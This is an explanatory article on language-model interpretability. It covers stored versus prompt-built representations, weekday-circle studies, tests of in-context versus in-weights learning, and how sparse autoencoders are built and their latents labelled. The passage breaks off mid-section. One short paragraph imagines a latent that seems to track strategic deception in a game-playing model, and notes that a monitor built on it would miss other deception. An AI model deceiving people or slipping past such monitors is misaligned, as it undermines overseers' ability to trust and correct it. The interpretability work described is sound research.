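# Training-time and inference-time representations in language models: how to tell them apart

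## What makes a representation a product of training or of the prompt?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. The program contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The weights then stay the same during the next stage, called inference, when the model computes a continuation of a prompt that someone types. The context is all the text available to the model at that moment, including the prompt and whatever the model has already added to it.

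A representation is a pattern of numbers inside a running model that stands for something, such as a day of the week or the truth of a statement. Some representations exist because of training and recur across conversations with different users. Others exist only because of something in the current prompt and disappear when it is removed. Anyone who wants to build a monitor on a representation, or to infer from it what a model has learned, needs to know which kind it is, and inspecting the representation on its own rarely shows this.

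### From tokens to directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B) that comes from a table in the weights. Every layer reads the current vectors and adds two contributions to each. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. For one token, the vector after layer L is

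h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the starting vector. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation.

Context enters the sum through attention. The starting vector for "Monday" is the same in a diary as in a shipping contract, apart from a position term that some models add. Attention then adds information from the preceding words, and a few layers later the two Mondays have different activations.

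Most work on what activations mean starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If φ is the direction for a concept and h is an activation, the projection φᵀh (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h pushes the output towards the concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, from a weak version, in which only some concepts work this way. They find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, but the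 directions then overlap, so a reading along one is partly affected by others.

The simplest tool for reading directions is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a named property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

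### One week, three cases

The days of the week are a convenient example because several groups have studied them with different tools. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the activations for the seven day names lie around a circle in calendar order. A circle spans two dimensions, so this is one of the counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Here, the plane containing the circle can be treated like a single direction.

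The calendar circle is a *stored feature*. Training fixed its meaning in the weights, and it does not depend on the current prompt. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation, worked out mainly for months, of why training should produce such a feature. How often two months appear near each other in text depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart they are in the year. If those frequencies are suitably normalised and arranged in a table with a row and a column for each month, each row is the one above it shifted by one place. The principal axes of any such table are sine and cosine waves. A model that compresses the table into vectors will therefore put month number n at about (cos 2πn/12, sin 2πn/12), plus smaller ripples of higher frequency, and those points form a circle.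 In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) list weekdays beside months among the structures with this origin and extend the proof to other kinds of symmetry.

Karkada and colleagues found the month circle both in large language models and in word embeddings, which are much simpler models that give each word one vector regardless of the surrounding text. Word embeddings have no prompt, so their month circle can come only from training.

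When a prompt mentions Monday, the model's representation of the day is a *stored feature that the prompt switches on*. The weights supply the circle of weekdays, and the prompt determines the point on it. Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts of the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", covering all seven days and durations from one to seven. To test whether the point affects the answer, they moved it to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. The output shifted towards the answer for the substituted day, and in early layers the shift was almost as large as when they replaced the whole activation. However, a model that stores the circle does not necessarily use it. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B.

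A prompt can also activate a stored feature to varying degrees. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As they made the wording more evenly balanced between the two days, the activations moved along the line for one of those days towards the centre of the circle on which the days lie, rather than around the circle to a point between Monday and Tuesday.

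Training seems to have stored the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to stand in a circle, and researchers interpolated the curve through them. Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases like "very early on Monday" push the activation slightly towards Sunday, and suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the push, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather produced pushes of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Weekdays are discrete to begin with, so the finding may not apply to colours, for example.

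In the third case, the prompt sets a new order for the days of the week, with Monday next to Thursday, Thursday next to Sunday, and so on around a ring. If the order is random, the model could not have learned it from any calendar in the training text. Any arrangement of activations that follows this order is *context-built structure*, which only the current prompt specifies and which disappears with the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) motivate the idea in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations") with a prompt announcing a new product named strawberry, which ought to change what "strawberry" represents in that conversation. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B many examples of neighbouring days on a scrambled ring, the new ring appeared in the activations alongside the old calendar circle.

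Structure built from the context still depends on the weights. Training produces the general ability to pick up an order from examples, and the prompt supplies the particular order. A freshly initialised model could not learn the order of the scrambled week. Researchers call the resulting change in behaviour in-context learning, in contrast to in-weights learning, where training updates leave a lasting change.

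### Where it comes from, and what changes it

An activation in a language model depends on both the weights θ and the context c, so it can be written as a = F(θ, c). In general, it can't be divided into a share due to θ and a share due to c. Suppose a model has one weight w and one input x, and its activation is w times x. With w = 2 and x = 3, the activation is 6, and no particular share of the 6 belongs to w. We can still measure the effect of changing either one. Raising x to 4 increases the activation by 2, while raising w to 5 instead increases it by 9. Similarly, the question of where a language model's representation comes from has a definite answer only if it means what would change that representation.

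A researcher can therefore change the prompt and keep the weights fixed, comparing F(θ, c) with F(θ, c′), or change the weights and keep the prompt fixed, comparing F(θ, c) with F(θ′, c). The weights θ′ might come from an earlier point in training, further training on new material, or a model trained on different text. The expected results differ among the three weekday cases.

| Case | Change the prompt, keep the weights | Change the weights, keep the prompt |
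|---|---|---|
| Stored feature: the calendar order | The order survives from context to context | A model without the relevant training lacks the order |
| Stored feature that the prompt switches on: a mention of Monday | The activation moves to another day's place, or the feature falls silent | The word no longer lands on a calendar circle |
| Context-built structure: a declared new order | The arrangement follows whichever order the prompt gives | Any model with enough ability to learn in context builds the same order |

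Gupta and colleagues applied the prompt manipulation to day names. They collected 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a day name and made seven versions of each, differing only in the day. The activations for any one day had a spread of 0.65 of the circle's radius, which is large given that neighbouring days are only 0.90 of a radius apart. Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together and kept their arrangement. Subtracting each excerpt's average over its seven versions reduced the spread to 0.23. The activation is therefore close to m(text) + v(day), where m is a shift that depends on the excerpt and the seven offsets v are nearly the same for every excerpt.

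So a single activation for "Monday" reflects both its context and Monday's place in an order that stays the same across contexts. All those thousands of contexts share the same weights, so the constant order is good evidence that the weights encode it. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers never varied the weights, and we can't tell from the experiment which part of training produced the order.

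Merely adding or removing a word is a weak test, because if a pattern appears only when the word is in the prompt, the prompt may have created the pattern or activated one already stored. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to assign a meaning that training cannot have supplied. For example, the seven days of the week can be arranged in a circle in 360 ways, ignoring direction, and the calendar order is one of them. If the prompt gives a different order, chosen at random, and the activations follow it, that order must have come from the prompt.

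A direction can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers with no earlier conversation in the context. After a short exchange in which the user said it was "opposite day", the same probe gave reversed readings. The weights had not changed, so what the probe was reading depended more on the prompt than it had seemed to.

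Changing the weights is harder to do and to interpret. Deleting the obvious training text may not remove the feature. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, word embeddings of moderate size still arranged the months in a circle, because many other words vary with the season and carry the same information. So a feature that survives such a deletion may still be a product of training. Comparing models is also difficult. Barez and colleagues point out that nothing in a transformer singles out particular axes of the residual stream, so two training runs can store the same circle in different planes. Researchers must compare the shapes or fit a common set of directions to both models, as a crosscoder does.

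### Sparse autoencoders, representation engineering and the frozen model

Researchers mostly use two families of methods to find directions in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rebuilds activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. Representation engineering takes directions from activations under contrasting prompts and uses them to read or change behaviour. A common shorthand is that SAEs find representations stored during training, while representation engineering finds those elicited by a prompt.

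The view does capture a difference in the data behind each method. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) fitted their SAEs to activations from one billion tokens of varied text. A direction has to be useful across many unrelated documents to be included in such an SAE's dictionary, so the peculiarities of any one prompt mostly have little effect. A steering vector, which representation engineers add to activations to change the output, is usually computed from far less data. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes its basic form as the average difference in activations between paired inputs that bring out contrasting behaviours. Any other differences between the two sets of inputs also affect that average.

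But in both cases the model is frozen, and the method works on the activations it produces when run on text. The word "learned" is ambiguous here, because an SAE is trained too, and what it learned may differ from what the model learned. The online essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features*, on whether an SAE's dictionary matches what the model learned, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on a large text collection that leaves out Wikipedia, and an SAE is then fitted to the model's activations on text that includes it. The essay predicts that the SAE would produce latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax and objective style, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to dedicate directions to them. Nobody ran the experiment, but the reasoning is sound, because the SAE's dictionary depends on the text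 the researcher chose for fitting it as well as on the model's weights.

The weekday circle is a counterexample to the shorthand in the other direction, because training stored it and yet 49 arithmetic prompts were enough to locate it. Engels and colleagues found it in Mistral 7B in two ways. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions, which gave a weekday plane at layer 8, and they fitted a circular probe using only activations from those prompts. They then used each to swap one day for another, and scored the swap by how far it moved the output towards the substituted day's answer, with more negative numbers meaning a stronger effect. At layer 8 the prompt-derived circle scored −2.58 and the SAE plane −2.01.

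The SAE plane did have one advantage. Applied two layers earlier, at layer 6, it still scored −2.32, while the circle fitted to the layer 8 prompt activations had no useful effect (0.029). Fitting to a broad corpus seems to have made the plane less specific to one layer and one task, but this doesn't prove where the representation came from. An SAE's output also depends partly on the prompt. The dictionary stays the same after fitting, but the prompt affects which latents are active on a given token and how strongly.

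### Two meanings of "timescale"

Training changes a model's weights over weeks or months, while a prompt takes effect in seconds and leaves the weights unchanged. Training and inference can therefore be called slow and fast processes. Part of the literature, however, uses "slow" and "fast" entirely within inference, to describe how quickly a quantity changes from token to token in a single text.

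Lubana and colleagues use the words in this token-by-token sense. They found that activations from the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one, and they divide each activation into a slow part, predictable from what came before, and a fast part that the latest token adds. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give every latent a speed of its own. In their design a latent has a state s that carries over from token to token:

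s_t = λ s_(t−1) + (1 − λ) a_t

Here a_t is the latent's new activity on token t, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns separately for each latent. With λ = 0.5, the state loses half its value at every token. With λ = 0.999, the maximum allowed, it takes about 690 tokens to lose half. Most latents are fast and respond to the current word, while a small group of slow ones accumulates information such as the subject being discussed. The idea comes from slow feature analysis, a line of neural network research from the 1990s and early 2000s that looked for meaningful factors among slowly varying quantities.

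The value of a slow latent is largely a record of the current text, and Luo and colleagues reset it to zero at the start of each training sequence. A fast latent that responds to the token "Monday" and is silent one word later may rely on a direction that has been in the weights since training ended. Confusing the two senses therefore leads a reader to treat slow features as stored ones, which is nearly backwards. In a diary entry headed "Monday", the response to the heading is fast, and the information that the whole entry concerns a Monday is slow. The representation of a scrambled week forms slowly, because the model needs many examples before the new ring appears, but it disappears when the prompt does.

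## How do behavioural tests separate stored knowledge from learning in context?

The reasoning behind the scrambled week also applies to a model's answers. Conversely, if nothing in the prompt helps with a question, a correct answer must come from the weights. Researchers can therefore compare a model's scores on questions answerable only from the context with its scores on questions answerable only from the weights.

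In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues built the version of this design that much later work adapts. They trained small transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model must predict. In the basic set-up, every character keeps the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character also appears three times among the eight images, so the model can be accurate either by reading the label from the sequence or by recalling it from training.

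The test for in-context learning uses two characters that the model has never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for that one sequence. If P and Q stand for drawings of the two characters, a test sequence could be:

P→0, Q→1, Q→1, P→0, Q→1, P→0, P→0, Q→1, P→?

The answer is 0, but it would be 1 in a sequence with the labels swapped, so the model can't get it from its weights. The researchers compare only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so chance accuracy is 50%.

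The test for in-weights learning uses nine different characters with their training labels:

A→17, B→803, C→256, D→1490, E→64, F→1102, G→391, H→928, K→?

If K's label during training was 540, the answer is 540, which appears nowhere in the sequence. A guess is right about once in 1,600 tries. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applies the same two tests to plain tokens. The context test uses rare tokens, and the weights test uses common ones and leaves the relevant pair out of the context.

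### Which training data favours which strategy

Chan and colleagues varied the training data and repeated both tests. A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same two effects. The model trained on 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each character, so rarity alone doesn't explain its weaker memory. In-context learning also improved when a character's label could change between sequences but stayed the same within each one. More varied drawings of each character had a similar effect, which surprised the researchers, because the variation hindered memorising more than it hindered looking back.

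When all characters were equally common, no model did well on both tests. Large language models have both abilities, and the researchers suspected that this was because some words are much more common than others. To test this, they made the character of rank x appear with probability proportional to 1/x^α, where a larger α means a more uneven distribution. With α = 0, the models learned only in context. With α = 3, the three most common characters made up 97% of the data, and in-context learning disappeared. With α = 1, the same model learned in context and remembered the ten most common characters, though it never memorised the rare ones. Word frequencies in many languages also follow roughly α = 1. The match is suggestive, but the best value may differ under another training regime.

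In-context learning also depended on the architecture. Recurrent networks, an older design that passes information along a sequence through a running memory, never scored above chance on the in-context test when trained on the same kind of data.

### Why in-context learning can appear and then fade

Some of these models began by learning in context and moved towards memory as training went on. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the change with a model made of two predictors and a gate:

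f(c, x) = α(c, x) · g(x) + (1 − α(c, x)) · h(c, x)

Here x is the query and c is the context. The in-weights predictor g uses only the query, and the in-context predictor h combines the labels in the context. The gate α (unrelated to the frequency exponent above) gives more weight to whichever predictor has the lower expected error on that input. The researchers also proved that the model can learn a good gate from its training losses, without access to the error on new data.

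The two errors behave differently as training continues. After N examples of an item, a good in-weights predictor exceeds the lowest achievable error by about

(C − 1)/2 · ln N / N

where C is the number of possible labels. With ten labels this comes to 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor has an error floor that more examples of the item don't lower, because irrelevant labels in the context dilute its answer. With the paper's illustrative settings and four irrelevant labels out of eight, the floor is at least 0.13. Going by these leading terms, the gate should switch to memory by about 200 examples. An item that turns up rarely takes longer to reach that point, so the model can already rely on memory for common items while it still uses the context for rare ones.

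Small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. In-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and increasing the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 delayed the fading. When the researchers doubled the noise in the inputs, which makes memorising harder, in-context learning didn't fade. But the theory explains the fading only where memory eventually gives better answers, so it doesn't explain why in-context learning also fades on tasks where both strategies could do equally well.

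### A strategy that needs both sources

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined such a task in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers on shorter Omniglot sequences, each with two labelled images and a query whose character always appeared in the context. They then used four tests. In the examples below, the training labels are X→24, Y→25 and Z→31.

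| Test | Example | Answer | What succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X→0, Y→1, X→? | 0 | Reading the pairing from the context |
| In-weights | Y→25, Z→31, X→? | 24 | Memory alone |
| Hybrid | Y→24, Z→31, X→? | 24 | Memory, with or without the help of seeing 24 in the context |
| Flip | X→25, Y→24, X→? | 25 or 24 | 25 means the context prevailed, 24 the stored pairing |

In-context learning emerged and later disappeared, as in earlier work, but the models did not switch to relying on memory alone. Late in training they scored 98.7% on the hybrid test and barely above chance on the in-weights test. They had stored which label belonged to which character, but could produce the label only if it appeared somewhere in the context. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. Because the models failed both of the original tests, someone who ran only those might have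 concluded that the models had stored nothing.

Both strategies also rely on attention heads in the second layer to find a label in the context and copy it to the output. While the model learns in context, first-layer heads attach information about each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can select the label whose image resembles the query. Later in training, the first-layer heads attend to their own token instead, and the second layer selects the label that training associated with the query. Inserting the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) hardly changed the model's behaviour after the initial phase of training.

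This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears. The networks got stuck for a long time on data that only in-context learning could solve, but they learned quickly once the researchers gave them second-layer weights from a model that had finished with the hybrid strategy. The hybrid strategy eventually replaces in-context learning because it matches the query to a fixed label, while in-context learning must match it to a different drawing of the same character. When Singh and colleagues made the drawing in the context identical to the query, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in 12-layer models trained this way.

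### Controlling the balance by forgetting

Changing the data is one way to shift a model between the two strategies. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) instead changed the weights directly, to study a strict form of in-context learning in which a model handles a word that its weights hold no information about. A person who reads "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun. To put a language model in the same position, they replaced the words' starting vectors with random numbers.

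They applied this test to checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of models that learn by filling in blanks, using a probe trained to tell nouns from adjectives. Accuracy on random words rose early in training and then fell to chance. The probe was trained on real words, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the probe came to rely on word identity while the activations still carried information from the sentence. However, the same rise and fall appeared in a synthetic task that scored the model's own answers.

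Active forgetting is a training technique that resets the whole table of starting vectors at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps. The model can't keep facts about words in that table for long, so it learns to infer them from the sentence. The model became almost perfect on unseen words but lost its preference for stored knowledge, even on common words. The researchers then limited the resets to the early part of training. Changing when the resets stopped let them adjust how much the model relied on memory for common words, and suitable settings produced a model that remembered common words and inferred rare ones.

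They also tried a milder version on GPT-2, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors at each step of a short fine-tuning run. This greatly improved the model's accuracy on logic problems containing an unseen word, while ordinary fine-tuning did not.

### Similar answers from different mechanisms

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A model can identify which training chain produced a sequence and use the probabilities it stored for that chain, or it can count the transitions in the sequence and predict from the counts. Only counting works well on a new chain, so testing on new chains can help show which strategy a model uses. Both strategies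 read the context, but the first uses it only to select among stored probabilities.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits behind the two strategies in a two-layer transformer. The counting strategy uses an induction head, an attention circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and uses what followed them. The retrieval strategy averages information about neighbouring states into a single vector that identifies the chain (a "task vector"), and a later MLP turns this vector into predictions. When the researchers inserted the vector from a chain B sequence while the model was processing chain A, the model predicted according to chain B.

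Which circuit prevailed depended on the number of training chains. Below about 94, the model memorised the chains and failed on new ones. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it first handled new chains well, then lost this ability as it memorised the training chains. Above 7,000, it should keep generalising indefinitely, though that figure is extrapolated from how long the ability lasted with fewer chains. The lower threshold depends on how quickly each circuit forms relative to the other. Slowing the learning of the induction head about doubled this threshold, and giving the model the identity of each chain raised it tenfold.

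However, different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Gibson and colleagues disabled the induction head by forcing the second attention layer to weight all positions equally. With enough training chains and wide enough vectors, the model could still generalise to new chains, because the averaging circuit can also carry transition statistics. A good score on new chains therefore shows that the answer came from the context, but not which activations carried it.

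In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the eight-pair Omniglot task again and recorded the query's final-layer activation when the context labelled its character 0, labelled it 1, or did not include it. The table gives results for 12-layer transformers trained with 90% bursty sequences.

| Frequency skew α | In-context test | In-weights test | What the activations distinguish |
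|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 4.1% | Mainly the label given in the context |
| 1 | 84.2% | 65.1% | Both, to some extent |
| 2 | 49.7% | 98.0% | Mainly the character |

Chen and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of information interfere because they share one space. They built a model called CoQE, in which one module encodes each image without access to the context, another encodes the context, and the answer depends on the inner product of the two results. When trained with added noise, CoQE scored 91.2% on the in-context test and 89.3% on the in-weights test. Without the noise, it scored 55.1% and 99.6%, so separate spaces alone did not protect in-context learning. Adding noise to an ordinary transformer didn't help either.

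In these experiments, the ordinary transformer scored at chance on the in-context test when trained with temporary forgetting. That doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Anand and colleagues designed the method for unfamiliar tokens, not for familiar kinds of input with new labels.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with a few layers and artificial data, and their results may not carry over to large language models. Making a model larger can raise or lower its score on in-context tests. In the Omniglot experiments with α = 1, the score rose from 50.0% with a 4-layer transformer to 84.2% with a 12-layer one, but fell to 49.8% when the larger model's image encoder was also widened.

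The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a study of 12 language models, including GPT-3, in which replacing the labels of the prompt's examples with random ones reduced performance only slightly. This suggests that the examples mostly helped the models to recognise a task they already knew. The survey also reports that smaller models tended to ignore flipped labels and follow the associations learned in training, while sufficiently large ones could learn a classification rule from labels with no relevant meaning.

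A clean test is harder to build for a large model because nobody can easily check everything in its training text. Chan, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the stored knowledge themselves. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live, one of which had the answer that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then stated in the prompt that Kaitlyn lives in the invented city of Kjheergg, and asked where she lives. The original model always answered from the prompt. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city instead, and even when it followed the prompt, it assigned the memorised answer a higher probability than the original model did.

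## What does a sparse autoencoder recover?

Behavioural tests don't show which activations carried an answer, and researchers can use a probe only to look for a property they have chosen in advance. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they can fit a dictionary of directions without choosing a property, then work out what each direction responds to.

### Superposition

An SAE's dictionary usually has many more directions than an activation has dimensions, because models store more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored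 four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also gives a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along the other two directions. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two seldom occur together and a simple threshold can remove the false readings. The number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so longer vectors have room for far more features.

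If a language model stores features this way, any single number in an activation mixes many of them. An SAE is designed to separate them, on the assumption that only a few are active at once.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z of latent activities, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation x̂:

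z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

where m is the number of latents. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct the activation by using nearly all its latents at once, and no single latent would need to mean anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early use of this loss on a small language model. The SAE processes each token's activation separately.

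Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0) for "Monday", (0, 1) for "medical appointment" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "program code". The encoder uses the same three directions with a bias of −0.5 for each latent, and the decoder has no bias. In a message from a dentist, the token "Monday" has the activation (3, 1).

| Latent | Projection of x | After the bias | Activity | Contribution to x̂ |
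|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | (2.5, 0) |
| Medical appointment | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| Program code | −2.6 | −3.1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5), and the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ = 1 the penalty is 3, so the loss is 3.5. Setting the biases to zero would make the reconstruction exact, but the activities would add up to 4, raising the loss to 4. The L1 penalty therefore makes the SAE's latent activities too small, an effect called shrinkage.

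*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided shrinkage with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest activities and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. In the example, k = 2 keeps the activities 3 and 1 and reconstructs the activation exactly, while k = 1 gives (3, 0).

Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each latent and leaves any activity above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their activities. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used JumpReLU for a set of SAEs on the Qwen3 models, with targets of 80 or 160 active latents per token in the smallest model.

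Reconstruction is still far from perfect at large scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation.

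The number of latents isn't an estimate of the number of features in the model either. Shi and colleagues describe a test on data made from two clusters of random points, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The penalty can also favour adding a latent for a combination of features. In the dentist example, a fourth latent pointing along (3, 1) could reconstruct the activation with an activity of 3.16, while the two separate latents need a total of 4.

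A specialised latent can take over part of a general latent's role, which is called absorption. Shi and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a latent for that word supplied the information about its first letter. Anyone relying on the S latent would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the letter. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger part, and so on.

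### How a latent gets its description

An SAE gives each latent a direction but no name. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses a common procedure for naming them. It collects passages of web text on which a latent is active, including those on which it is most active, and marks the active tokens. A language model reads the passages and writes a short description. A language model is then given the description and 14 new passages, ten chosen at random and four chosen because the latent is active on them, and predicts which ones activate the latent. The latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

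*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the passages where a feature is inactive make it possible to catch descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" covers every case where the feature was active, and it scored well under an older method that put little weight on false alarms.

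Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well the text that activated a latent matched the latent's description. They also changed the latents' activity and checked that the output changed accordingly. Their latent for the Golden Gate Bridge became active on pictures of the bridge, even though they had fitted the SAE only to text. A latent that keeps the same meaning across such varied inputs is a good candidate for a stored feature.

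However, a good description doesn't show that the model uses the concept. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features* describes a hypothetical SAE fitted to a model that plays Risk and Civilization. One latent might seem to represent strategic deception, while the model relies on a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor built on that latent would then miss other kinds of deception. Evaluation scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, but did worse when researchers tried to control a specific behaviour by editing a few latents.

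### One direction in every context

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) writes the contribution of latent i to the SAE's reconstruction as z_i d_i, where z_i is the latent's activity and d_i is its dictionary vector, which is the same in every context. If a prompt creates a new arrangement, such as the days of the week in a scrambled order, the SAE can represent it only as a new combination of existing latents, and whatever the combination misses becomes reconstruction error.

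Both can happen at once. Suppose a prompt produces the activation (0, −1) in the small example. The dictionary could represent it exactly, as 0.75 times the Monday direction plus 1.25 times the code direction. But the encoder only computes the activation's projection onto each latent's direction and doesn't search for the best combination. The three projections are 0, −1 and 0.8, so a TopK encoder activates only the code latent, at 0.8. The reconstruction, (−0.48, −0.64), leaves 36% of the activation's squared length unexplained. A researcher looking at the latents would see signs of program code but no sign of anything new.

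Koromilas and colleagues addressed a related limitation: adding a dictionary's latents for "star" and "coffee" can't distinguish Starbucks from a text that mentions both. Their PolySAE adds terms that multiply the activations of two or three latents, so a latent's effect on the reconstruction depends on which others are active. Across four language models, this improved the average score of probes that used the latents by about 8%. The learned interactions had almost no correlation with how often the latents occurred together (0.06), which suggests that they captured more than co-occurrence. But the interaction terms are also fixed after fitting, so PolySAE can't add a new direction for a prompt either.

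A fixed direction can mean different things in different texts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many come in pairs with opposite directions. In one text, a pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

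To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one side of a pair and asked a language model to judge which side's example passages the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge was undecided in about 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The latents may work as registers that hold whatever topic is current, although the researchers couldn't rule out that they represent a general property that people find hard to describe. If they are registers, the direction is stored, but its content comes from the context.

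### Removing one latent in many contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., July 2026) tested this distinction by measuring how latents affect the output. The paper borrows two terms from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer gives the data's location. A *value-like* feature is tied to stable information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt supplies.

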